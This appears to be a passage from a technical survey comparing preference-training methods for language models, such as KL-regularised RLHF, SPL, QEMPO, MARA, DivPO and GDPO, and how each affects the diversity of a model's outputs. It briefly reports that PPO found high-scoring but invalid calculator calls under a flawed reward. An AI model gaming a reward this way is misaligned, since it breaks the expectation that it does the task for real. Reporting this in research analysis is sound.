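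Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, argue that this property helps GFlowNets capture targets with several modes. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) reports a test on Bayesian structure learning, the task of inferring which variables influence which. Trajectory balance and direct minimisation of the KL divergence behaved alike when trained on samples from the current policy, as the theory predicts. When the samples came from another policy, the KL method needed importance weights and lost accuracy as the problems became harder, while the balance losses stayed accurate. This test isolates the effect of using samples from another policy better than most comparisons do, but it did not involve text.

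The best-known result on text is less clear-cut. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-J to solve arithmetic problems step by step with a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not seen in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

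The GFlowNet learned from a mixture of its own samples, more random samples, and a replay buffer that started with 50 worked solutions. Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's failure partly to a reward that did not distinguish good reasoning from bad, since PPO found high-scoring texts that weren't valid calls to the calculator. They credit the GFlowNet's success to matching the whole distribution instead of one mode. But the two methods differed in target, loss and data at once, and the worked solutions in the buffer could have kept the GFlowNet near valid reasoning. Learning from old answers is not an advantage over DPO, which also trains on fixed answers without importance weights.

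Learning from any data also requires that the data eventually cover every possible answer. Suppose a dataset contains only ac and bd, with terminal rewards of 1 and 0.25. A model with $Z = 1.25$ that writes ac 80% of the time and bd 20% of the time has zero trajectory balance loss on both. It never writes ad, which should appear a quarter of the time, but the loss on this dataset doesn't penalize the omission.

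Samples from the policy can hide the same problem. A model that always starts with *a* and has learned $Z = 1.5$ instead of 2 can satisfy every balance condition on the answers it writes. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, show that the full gradient of the average loss contains a term that lowers the loss in this way, by steering the policy away from answers with large errors. Standard GFlowNet training omits this term. Their method adds it back with the opposite sign, but only for answers that the policy writes too rarely, which steers the policy toward those answers. They prove that this keeps the correct target in simplified models, and it converged faster than trajectory balance on standard benchmarks. According to *Avoid What You Know* (2026), the main practical concern with GFlowNets is often finding the diverse, high-reward objects that their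 objective is meant to produce.

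## Choosing how concentrated the trained model should be

A GFlowNet loss and KL-regularised training have the same optimum if they use the same terminal reward, so if that optimum is narrow, changing the loss can't widen it. In the four-answer example, the target distribution narrows quickly as the KL strength $\beta$ falls:

| $\beta$ | ac | ad | bc and bd, each | Entropy (bits) | Average reward |
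|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

An entropy of 2 bits is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely answers. At 0.01 bits, the next sample will almost certainly repeat the last one. These figures are for the exact solution, before any training error.

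Developers choose a small $\beta$ anyway because, as the last column shows, the policy still produces one of the two worst answers a quarter of the time at $\beta = 1$. The right value also depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Preference data fix that scale under the Bradley–Terry model, but a program that marks answers 0 or 1 uses its own, so $\beta = 0.1$ can concentrate the policy much more in one project than in another.

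### When raters disagree

The same arithmetic applies to people with different opinions. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley–Terry rewards differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the target has

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Slocum and colleagues derive this result and give the example of an 80% majority. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, odds of 4 to 1 among the raters become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in the model. A 55–45 split becomes 7.4 to 1 at the same $\beta$ and about half a billion to one at $\beta = 0.01$. In their survey on income inequality, the option with 55% support would get 99.996% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$.

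Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the other 20% hold a different view, the model has erased it. If they misread the answers, the exponent removes their mistakes, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's dialogue data is probably random error. The labels look the same in both cases, so developers have to decide how much of the disagreement to keep.

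### Separating entropy from the pull towards the reference

The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi).$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the policy writes texts that are unlikely under the reference policy. The other term, $H(\pi)$, is the policy's entropy. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, although its entropy term is the only part of the objective that directly rewards variety. But they are right that a single coefficient controls both terms, so developers can't increase the reward for variety without also increasing the penalty on texts that are unlikely under the reference policy.

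Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each part its own coefficient:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

The substitution behind DPO turns this into a loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}} = -\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

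Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds in the model match the odds among the raters, apart from the influence of the reference policy, which weakens as $\alpha$ grows. With the reference policy that starts with b 90% of the time, the ordinary target at $\beta = 1$ started with a only 25% of the time. Keeping $\alpha = 1$ and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that to 71%. Reducing the reference policy's influence helps if that policy is biased, but hurts if it is what keeps the text sensible.

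Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's dialogues with $\beta = 0.1$ and ratios $\alpha/\beta$ from 1 to 11. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. In all nine combinations, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO sampled at higher temperatures. In six, it also beat every sampling filter they tried, such as top-p, which drops the least likely tokens before sampling. Quality fell at high ratios, though the text stayed mostly readable.

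They also tested search on mathematics problems, with up to 128 attempts at each. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a raised temperature, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO was best. The formula for the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^N$, explains the difference. Raising the chance of success on a hard problem from 1% to 2% raises the success rate over 128 attempts from 72% to 92%, while lowering it on an easy problem from 50% to 40% barely changes the success rate. With a single attempt, the 10-point loss on the easy problem is larger than the 1-point gain on the hard one.

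### Why a higher sampling temperature is not always enough

Raising the sampling temperature $t$ is the easiest way to make samples less concentrated because it requires no training. It raises each next-token probability to the power $1/t$ and renormalises. In the running example, sampling the $\beta = 0.1$ target at $t = 10$ gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.11 for ac, ad, bc and bd, close to those of the $\beta = 1$ target.

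A real vocabulary contains thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Suppose a model gives one sensible token a probability of 99.9% and each of 1,000 nonsensical tokens a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 1.2, each nonsensical token rises to about one in 100,000, and their combined probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of generating 100 tokens without a nonsensical one falls from 90% to 37%. This fits what Slocum and colleagues saw in their two-sentence stories, where DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced more varied doctors but also strings that were not words. Adjusting the temperature is enough when the answer is a single token, as in multiple-choice questions, or when a check can easily discard the failures.

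Slocum and colleagues describe $\alpha/\beta$ as a temperature for whole answers, because SPL's target is DPO's target raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. They attribute SPL's advantage to this transformation keeping whole answers in the same order of probability, but that can't be the full explanation. At a whole-answer temperature above 1, a partial text gains probability if its continuations are spread over many possibilities, and nonsense has the most continuations. The exact target could therefore contain more nonsense than token-by-token sampling at the same temperature. SPL's fluency more likely comes from its training, which starts from a fluent model and compares only the answers in the dataset, so it does little to make nonsense more likely.

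### Maximising entropy at a fixed quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average reward is at least that of the usual RLHF solution. Their method, QEMPO, has the target $\pi^* \propto e^{\lambda r}$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the constraint. The reference policy disappears, which saves memory, and the offline loss is DPO without $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

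$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QEMPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}\right).$$

A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the divergence from the reference policy, using multipliers $\lambda_1$ for quality and $\lambda_2$ for divergence.

QEMPO and QEMPO-KL have the same offline losses as SPL, although Pan and colleagues present them as distinct methods. Collecting the terms of the QEMPO-KL loss gives exactly the SPL loss with $\alpha = (1+\lambda_2)/\lambda_1$ and $\beta = \lambda_2/\lambda_1$, and QEMPO is the case $\beta = 0$. The two families still gave different results in their experiments, which measured diversity as an average of lexical, semantic and syntactic scores, and quality as the MT-Bench score.

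| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: diversity | Quality | Llama-3.1-8B: diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 37.33 | 7.78 | 39.51 | 7.67 |
| RLHF baseline | 36.95 | 7.90 | 38.03 | 7.80 |
| SPL | 40.75 | 7.82 | 37.19 | 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 38.72 | 7.92 | 39.24 | 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 38.34 | 7.96 | 39.74 | 7.31 |

Pan and colleagues attribute SPL's poor results on Llama to the way it separates entropy from cross-entropy. Since QEMPO-KL minimises the same loss as SPL, the gap between them must come from the coefficients or from chance variation in training.

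Their entropy theorem doesn't explain QEMPO's gains either. It ranks QEMPO above QEMPO-KL provided $\lambda$ is at most $\lambda_1/(1+\lambda_2)$. That limit is about 71 with the experiments' settings, but Pan and colleagues used $\lambda = 250$. QEMPO's exact target therefore raises $e^r$ to the 250th power, compared with the 100th for the RLHF baseline at $\beta = 0.01$. With the uniform reference policy of the running example, QEMPO's target would be narrower than the baseline's. The extra variety probably reflects how far the models moved towards their targets in one pass over the data at a very low learning rate.

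When Pan and colleagues removed the reference policy and trained on fresh samples from the model, entropy rose too far and the reward collapsed. Encouraging entropy only on correct answers fixed this. Both variants then roughly matched RLHF on the first attempt at mathematics problems and outperformed it as the number of attempts grew. So QEMPO is a reasonable choice for light training of a model that already writes well, or for tasks where a program can recognise correct answers.

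### Does the objective always have a single peak?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general case that the usual targets concentrate on one kind of answer. The argument starts from the log-odds of two answers in the target:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

KL-regularized training can produce a single peak in two ways. The first is when rewards differ and $\beta$ is small. Some projects set $\beta$ as low as 0.001, at which a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. The second is when answers have equal rewards but very different probabilities under the reference policy. The odds between them then stay the same as the reference policy's, whatever the value of $\beta$.

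When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ mainly determines which answer is more likely after training. In one of the paper's simulations, the better answer has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95 under the reference policy, while the other has 0.75 and −4.05. The trained model gives them equal probability at $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or 0.132. A smaller $\beta$ makes the better answer more likely, and a larger one favours the answer with the higher reference probability. With many good answers, a single $\beta$ generally can't make them all equally likely.

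The title is stronger than this result supports, since a target with a moderate $\beta$ and similar rewards can have several peaks. The second condition is also a failure to correct the reference policy, not a loss of variety in training. If every correct answer has reward 1, the exact target removes the wrong answers and keeps the reference policy's distribution among the correct ones.

The result was worse in the paper's own experiment, where a 3-billion-parameter model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The target would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that wrote only 2s by the end can't have matched it.

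*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. The ideal policy is the reference policy with its invalid answers removed, but the network may not be able to represent it exactly. The best policy it can represent may then be repetitive, even though the ideal policy is varied. Suppose one policy writes varied answers that are valid 99% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1, and another repeats a single valid answer, at a divergence of 8. The repetitive policy's reward is 0.01 higher and its penalty is $7\beta$ larger, so it scores higher overall whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.0014.

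GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the target becomes even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for good answers and an anchor $z$, the good answer that the reference policy finds most likely. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

The term $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same correction that KL-regularised training would have needed in the random-number task, and it makes all good answers equally likely. In that task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions for a chat model, MARA with the usual penalty scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA. The number of distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, an increase of about one standard error,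 and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly.

The change adds almost no computation, but its results depend heavily on the threshold. A strange text that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold gets the same probability as the best answer, and the bonus is largest for the texts with the lowest probability under the reference policy. MARA is enough when a reliable check separates good answers from bad ones and all good answers should be equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each sampled reward by the answer's probability. Without a KL penalty, this method aims for probabilities proportional to the rewards, so an answer with reward 2 becomes twice as likely as one with reward 1, rather than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely.

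### Replacing the KL penalty

Fawkes and Hartford changed the divergence that measures the distance to a fixed target. Changing the divergence in the penalty changes the target itself. The usual candidate is the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the direction that TDPO measures at each position. Its target is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$, larger than any reward, makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no exponential in this formula, so the target narrows more slowly. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, ac gets 93% instead of 99.9%, and bd gets 1.8% instead of one in a million.

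*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this target collapses too. If the reference policy gives the best answer a probability of 0.25, the bound guarantees that answer at least 99% of the target's probability once its reward lead reaches $75\beta$. Under the usual penalty, a lead of $5.7\beta$ is enough. At $\beta = 0.001$, a lead of 0.1 equals $100\beta$, which exceeds both thresholds. For answers with equal rewards, the forward KL leaves the reference policy's odds unchanged, as the usual penalty does.

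Chaoqi Wang and colleagues tried changing the penalty in DPO in 2023, using several f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the usual reverse KL gave the highest accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the lowest accuracy and the most diversity. Researchers working on reasoning have since disagreed about whether this trade-off is worthwhile. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that alternative divergences are a neglected way to stop models from losing accuracy over repeated attempts. In an ablation in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed. Changing the penalty makes most sense when rewards differ moderately and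 some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### Choosing training pairs for rarity

DivPO, from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, it samples a pool of answers and scores them with a reward model. It then takes the answers near the top and bottom of the reward range, with a parameter $\rho$ setting the width of both bands. The chosen answer is the rarest in the top band, and the rejected answer is the most common in the bottom band. Rarity can be measured by the answer's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by using another language model as a judge. With $\rho = 0$, the method reduces to DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

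One test asked for a fictional person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. When training used fresh samples, unique attributes made up 8.5% of DPO's valid outputs and 54.1% of DivPO's, with almost no loss of valid formatting. The "45.6%" gain in the abstract is the difference in percentage points; DivPO's share is more than six times DPO's.

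The test on general instructions is more demanding, because quality there is harder to preserve:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Unique words over 32 samples | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 23.6% | 1,393 | 2,643 |
| DPO | 41.3% | 995 | 1,915 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.4$ | 42.3% | 1,455 | 2,138 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.5$ | 31.3% | 1,910 | 3,878 |

At $\rho = 0.4$, DivPO's answers used 46% more distinct words than DPO's but were only 12% longer, so length explains only part of the gain. Their win rates differ by less than the standard error. At $\rho = 0.5$, the chosen and rejected bands meet, mediocre answers can count as chosen, and quality drops.

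DivPO needs a reward model and a pool of answers to every prompt, 32 in this experiment, so it can't work directly on a dataset with only two answers per prompt. It also has no explicit target distribution. If the rarer answer wins every comparison in a fixed dataset, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, and the final balance depends on when training stops. That is acceptable for getting more varied stories or characters from an existing DPO pipeline, but producing answers in particular proportions, such as the shares of opinion in a survey, requires a method with an explicit target.

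## GDPO: detailed balance on preference pairs

GFlowNet-DPO (GDPO; other methods share the abbreviation) applies a GFlowNet loss to a fixed dataset with two answers per prompt. Unlike DivPO, it needs no reward model and no pool of sampled answers. Kwon and colleagues presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which are older and much smaller than the models in most of the later experiments described above.

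GDPO treats preference training as Bayesian inference. The reference policy gives the prior probability of an answer, and the raters' choices are the evidence. A GFlowNet should then sample each answer in proportion to its reference probability times a factor that depends on whether raters preferred it.

### The algorithm

Training starts from the reference policy, which is a model fine-tuned on the chosen answers. Each update takes a batch of preference pairs and computes a reward at every position of both answers. The loss for one answer is detailed balance in the form that Hu and colleagues introduced, with the flow through a text estimated as its reward divided by the probability of stopping there:

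$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \sum_t \left(\log \frac{R(s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(\text{stop} \mid s_{t+1})}{R(s_{t+1})\,\pi(\text{stop} \mid s_t)}\right)^2.$$

The update adds the losses of the chosen and rejected answers with equal weight. If developers train only a small set of added parameters, they don't need a second copy of the model, because they can switch those parameters off and use the same network as the reference policy.

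The reward of the text $s_{t+1}$, which ends with the token $a_t$, is

$$\log R(s_{t+1}) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{stop} \mid s_{t+1})^{1/\gamma} + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \log p(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

The first term keeps the policy close to the reference. The middle term rewards texts after which the reference policy would stop. Kwon and colleagues warn that without it, answers may end abruptly, because the loss treats every prefix as a possible finished text. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5. The last term applies only at the end of an answer and contains the preference label $p$, which is 1 if $y$ is the chosen answer and 0 if it is the rejected one.

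The other answer in the pair, $y'$, affects this loss only through the label. The loss therefore doesn't compare the two answers, and the same procedure would work on single answers that raters had marked as good or bad.

### The preference term

The preference term can't work as printed. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the chosen answer gets no bonus, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single rejected answer makes the loss infinite. The original formula also places the marker for the final token inside the logarithm, which, taken literally, gives every earlier token a log reward of minus infinity in both chosen and rejected answers.

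The paper also gives inconsistent values for the coefficient $\alpha$. In the text, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, but the table of settings lists 5.0 for dialogue and 2.0 for summaries. The two would agree if the table listed $1/\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ 0.2 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries. It remains unclear which $\alpha$ the experiments used and how they handled the logarithm of 0, since the paper's short code listing takes already computed rewards as its input.

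The formula makes sense if $p$ is a Bradley–Terry probability instead of a hard label. In the running example, raters prefer ac to bd with probability 0.8, so the two log rewards differ by

$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(\log 0.8 - \log 0.2\big) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log 4.$$

This is the reward gap divided by $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ has the same role as the KL strength $\beta$ in the closed-form solution. Kwon and colleagues say that a trained reward model could supply the reward, but they did not try it. Its predicted probabilities would lie strictly between 0 and 1, which would remove the infinities.

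The uncertainty about $\alpha$ matters for diversity. With $\alpha = 5$, the target would multiply the odds of ac against bd by $4^{1/5}$, or about 1.3. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it would multiply them by $4^5$, or 1,024. The DPO baseline for dialogue used $\beta = 0.1$, which multiplies them by about a million. With either value of $\alpha$, GDPO has a much broader target than the DPO baseline, and a broader target produces more varied answers regardless of the loss.

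The code may instead replace the logarithm of 0 with a finite penalty $-c$. If 80% of raters prefer ac, the penalty falls on bd 80% of the time and on ac 20% of the time. A squared loss is minimised at the average, so the log rewards would differ by $0.6c$. The gap could not exceed $c$ even if raters were unanimous, whereas the DPO loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the gap grows. This limit would suit one of GDPO's purposes, since Kwon and colleagues criticise DPO for overfitting to the preference labels.

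### The reference and stopping terms

The reference term also has a problem. The balance condition requires $R(s)$ to be the reward of the whole text $s$, but the printed term contains only the probability of its last token. In the running example, the reference policy picks every token with probability one half. The texts a and ac would both get a reference reward of 0.5, although the probability of writing a and then c is 0.25. In an exact solution, the plausibility of the earlier tokens would have no effect, and most of the probability would go to nonsense that ends in a plausible token.

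The trained models did write recognisable English. The code may add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens so far, which would make the reward correct. One pass over the data at a low learning rate may also have left the policy too close to its starting point for the error to matter.

The stopping term looks too small for its purpose. Suppose the reference policy stops with probability one in a million just before a sentence's full stop, and with probability 0.2 just after it. The stopping probabilities alone then make the estimated flow fall by a factor of about 200,000 across one token, which adds about 12 to the error. Updates reduce this error by making the model more likely to stop before the full stop and less likely to stop after it. This would lead to the abrupt endings the term is meant to prevent.

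With $\gamma = 0.5$, the printed term offsets the error by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Adding the plain logarithm of the stopping probability would cancel the error. Kwon and colleagues found it helpful to keep $\gamma$ at 0.5 or lower, but a lower $\gamma$ makes the printed term even smaller. They also call the term a "log probability" in the text, which suggests that the exponential in the equation and the pseudocode is a mistake or that the code does something else.

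### How far a label reaches

The preference label enters the loss only at the end of an answer. If we again assume that a rejected answer carries a finite penalty there, the update makes its last token less likely, and makes the model less likely to stop after that token and more likely to stop one token earlier. None of these changes concerns the phrase that made the answer bad, unless that phrase comes at the end.

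Detailed balance can propagate a correction backward one token at a time, but this takes repeated updates on the same text. GDPO trained on the dialogue data for only one epoch, or about 2,650 updates for 170,000 pairs at 64 pairs per batch. Within a single answer, the preference label could therefore affect earlier tokens only through the parameters that all positions share.

Kwon et al. expect GDPO to assign credit to tokens much as DPO does, citing Rafailov et al. and Zhong et al. on DPO's token rewards. The derivations in those papers depend on the DPO loss, in which the label affects the update for every token after the two answers diverge. The GDPO paper includes no test of token credit, such as the one with planted errors in Reddit summaries.

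### Diversity in the dialogue experiment

The main experiment used Anthropic's dialogues and compared GDPO with seven other methods: supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, three methods that use a reference policy (PPO, DPO and IPO, a regularised relative of DPO), and three preference losses that don't (CPO, SLiC and ORPO). To measure diversity, Kwon and colleagues used the SentenceBERT network to convert the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, then took the average cosine distance between pairs of answers. A higher average means the answers are less alike.

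| Method | Diversity at temperature 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Mean tokens at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.4 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 75 |
| PPO | 38.1 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 80 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 176 |
| IPO | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 248 |
| CPO | 41.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 278 |
| SLiC | 40.5 | 47.2 | 55.4 | 270 |
| ORPO | 38.2 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 80 |
| GDPO | 42.4 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 69 |

At temperature 1.0, GDPO has almost twice the diversity of DPO, a gap of 33.7 points. But DPO is a weak baseline here, because it lost 19.3 points, about a third of the supervised model's diversity. GDPO scores 14.4 points above the supervised model, which had no preference training, so GDPO adds diversity as well as preserving it.

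Most of that gain disappears at slightly lower temperatures. At 0.8, GDPO's diversity is 2.8 points above the supervised model's and 1.2 points above CPO's. Its diversity rises by 19 points between 0.8 and 1.0, compared with 7 for the supervised model. If GDPO had learned several equally likely kinds of answer to each prompt, a temperature of 0.8 should have left most of that variety intact. The large rise suggests that much of the extra diversity at 1.0 comes from unlikely tokens, which a lower temperature suppresses. GDPO's advantage over DPO is more robust, since GDPO at 0.6 is still more varied than DPO at 1.0.

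### Win rates and higher temperatures

To measure quality, Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a sampled answer was more helpful than the reference answer in the dataset. They also raised DPO's sampling temperature to test whether that would give the same variety as GDPO.

| Method | Temperature | Win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7 ± 9.03 | 69.0 |
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8 ± 1.91 | 35.3 |
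| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.78 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6 ± 13.2 | 50.8 |

GDPO's win rate at temperature 1.0 is 8.1 points below DPO's. If the figures after the ± are standard errors, as in the paper's plots, the standard error of this difference is about 9.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 10-point lead for GDPO to a 26-point deficit. Kwon and colleagues note that GDPO's range stretches to that of DPO and IPO. The error bar does reach that far, but it is wide because the estimate is imprecise, so it cannot establish that the methods are equally good.

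The paper's best evidence for GDPO is the comparison with DPO at temperature 1.2, where the win rates are close but GDPO's diversity is 26 points higher. At 1.5, DPO's text degenerates and its win rate collapses, yet its diversity is still lower than GDPO's. So raising the temperature of this DPO model does not reproduce GDPO's results.

Two other controls would have been more demanding. One is the supervised model at a higher temperature, since its diversity starts from 54.6 instead of 35.3. That diversity rises by about 7 points for every 0.2 of temperature, so it would match GDPO's near a temperature of 1.4 if the trend continued. The supervised model's win rate at that temperature is unknown. The other control is DPO with a larger $\beta$, which gives a broader target. For dialogue, Kwon and colleagues list only $\beta = 0.1$.

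The experiment also doesn't compare win rates at equal diversity. GDPO at temperature 0.8 and DPO at temperature 1.5 have almost the same diversity score (50.0 and 50.8). DPO's win rate at 1.5 is only 20.6, so GDPO might do much better, but the paper reports no win rate for GDPO below temperature 1.0.

### Short answers and strange answers

GDPO's answers average 69 tokens and DPO's 176, so the difference in diversity could partly reflect length. Kwon and colleagues report no significant correlation between length and this measure of diversity. Their figures partly support this, since CPO and SLiC averaged 278 and 270 tokens per answer but were about as varied as the supervised model, which averaged 75. Across all eight methods the correlation is about −0.4, but eight data points are too few to tell whether length has no effect or a large one. Comparing short and long answers from the same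 model would be a better test.

DPO's lead over GDPO in the win rates may partly reflect DPO's longer answers. Judge models often rate longer answers higher, and GPT-4's judgements here had no correction for length.

The sampled answers in the paper's appendix show how bad text can raise the diversity score. On a question about remembering passwords, SLiC scored 64.5 and GDPO 39.9, but one of SLiC's answers switched from passwords to a violent passage about an ethnic group. When a user asked where to dump an old sofa, PPO scored 91.7 with three answers that named no place to take it. GDPO scored lower, at 73.5, but two of its three answers at least suggested a way to get rid of the sofa. On a question about causing destruction, GDPO had the highest score, 91.0, but one of its answers was barely intelligible.

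Kwon and colleagues examined some samples because GPT-4 does not always agree with human readers. In one dialogue, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. Kwon and colleagues judge GDPO's replies considerate because they address the feelings behind the drinking, and judge those from the supervised model and ORPO short and unhelpful. Their reading is reasonable, but three samples per method do not show how often GDPO writes such replies.

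### Summaries

GDPO did worse on summaries of Reddit posts. The paper shows the win rates only in scatter plots, for two versions of the judge's instructions, one of which adds concision as a criterion. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that summaries need consistency more than diversity.

A dialogue can continue in many directions, but a summary has to keep the facts of the post, so some variations are errors. For example, the paper shows summaries of a post in which a homeless man encourages the writer after a break-up. One GDPO summary adds that the man said how much he loved the writer, which appears in neither the reference summary nor any other method's samples.

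GDPO's lead in diversity also looks smaller here. On the three posts with printed samples, its score averages 34.5, compared with 29.3 for DPO and 35.0 for SLiC, but three posts are too few to establish a difference. The theory does predict a smaller gap, because the DPO baseline for this task used $\beta = 0.5$, which made its target much broader than in the dialogue experiment.

### Later comparisons

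Later papers support one half of the result, the loss of variety under DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) measured diversity on the same dialogues with 25 answers per prompt, at temperature 1.0 and the same top-p of 0.95. DPO was less varied than both versions of the paper's own method, EXPO, on every measure, including an entropy measure that corrects for length. DPO's self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of different answers overlaps, was 0.93, compared with 0.90 and 0.88 for EXPO.

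Evidence about GDPO itself appears to come only from the original experiments with small OPT models. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) tested quality and diversity on these dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close in size to the larger OPT model, but its named baselines are DPO and related losses. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also applied a balance loss to the dataset, but its main comparisons are with DPO and with methods that steer a model during generation. *GFlowPO* (2026) reviews GFlowNet training for language models, covering reasoning, prompts that expose harmful behaviour, and prompts for image generators, but includes no method that learns from preference pairs.

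## LLMdoctor: contrasted prompts and subtrajectory balance

GDPO's preference label enters its loss only at the end of an answer. LLMdoctor, which Shen and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, gives rewards to tokens throughout the answer. A small model called the doctor learns from these rewards through subtrajectory balance, the GFlowNet loss that compares the flows at the two ends of every segment. The large model that generates the answers, called the patient, stays frozen, and the doctor adjusts the patient's next-token probabilities during generation.

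### Scoring tokens with two prompts

The first stage needs no new model. A supervised fine-tuned model reads every answer in a preference dataset twice, once after a prompt that asks for helpful and accurate replies, and once after a prompt that asks for unhelpful ones. Let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be its next-token probabilities under the two prompts. The gap for a token is

$$\Delta_t = \big|\log \pi^+(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi^-(a_t \mid s_t)\big|.$$

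The method divides each gap by the average gap $\bar\Delta$ and applies the function tanh, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$S_t = \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_t}{\tau\,\bar\Delta}\right).$$

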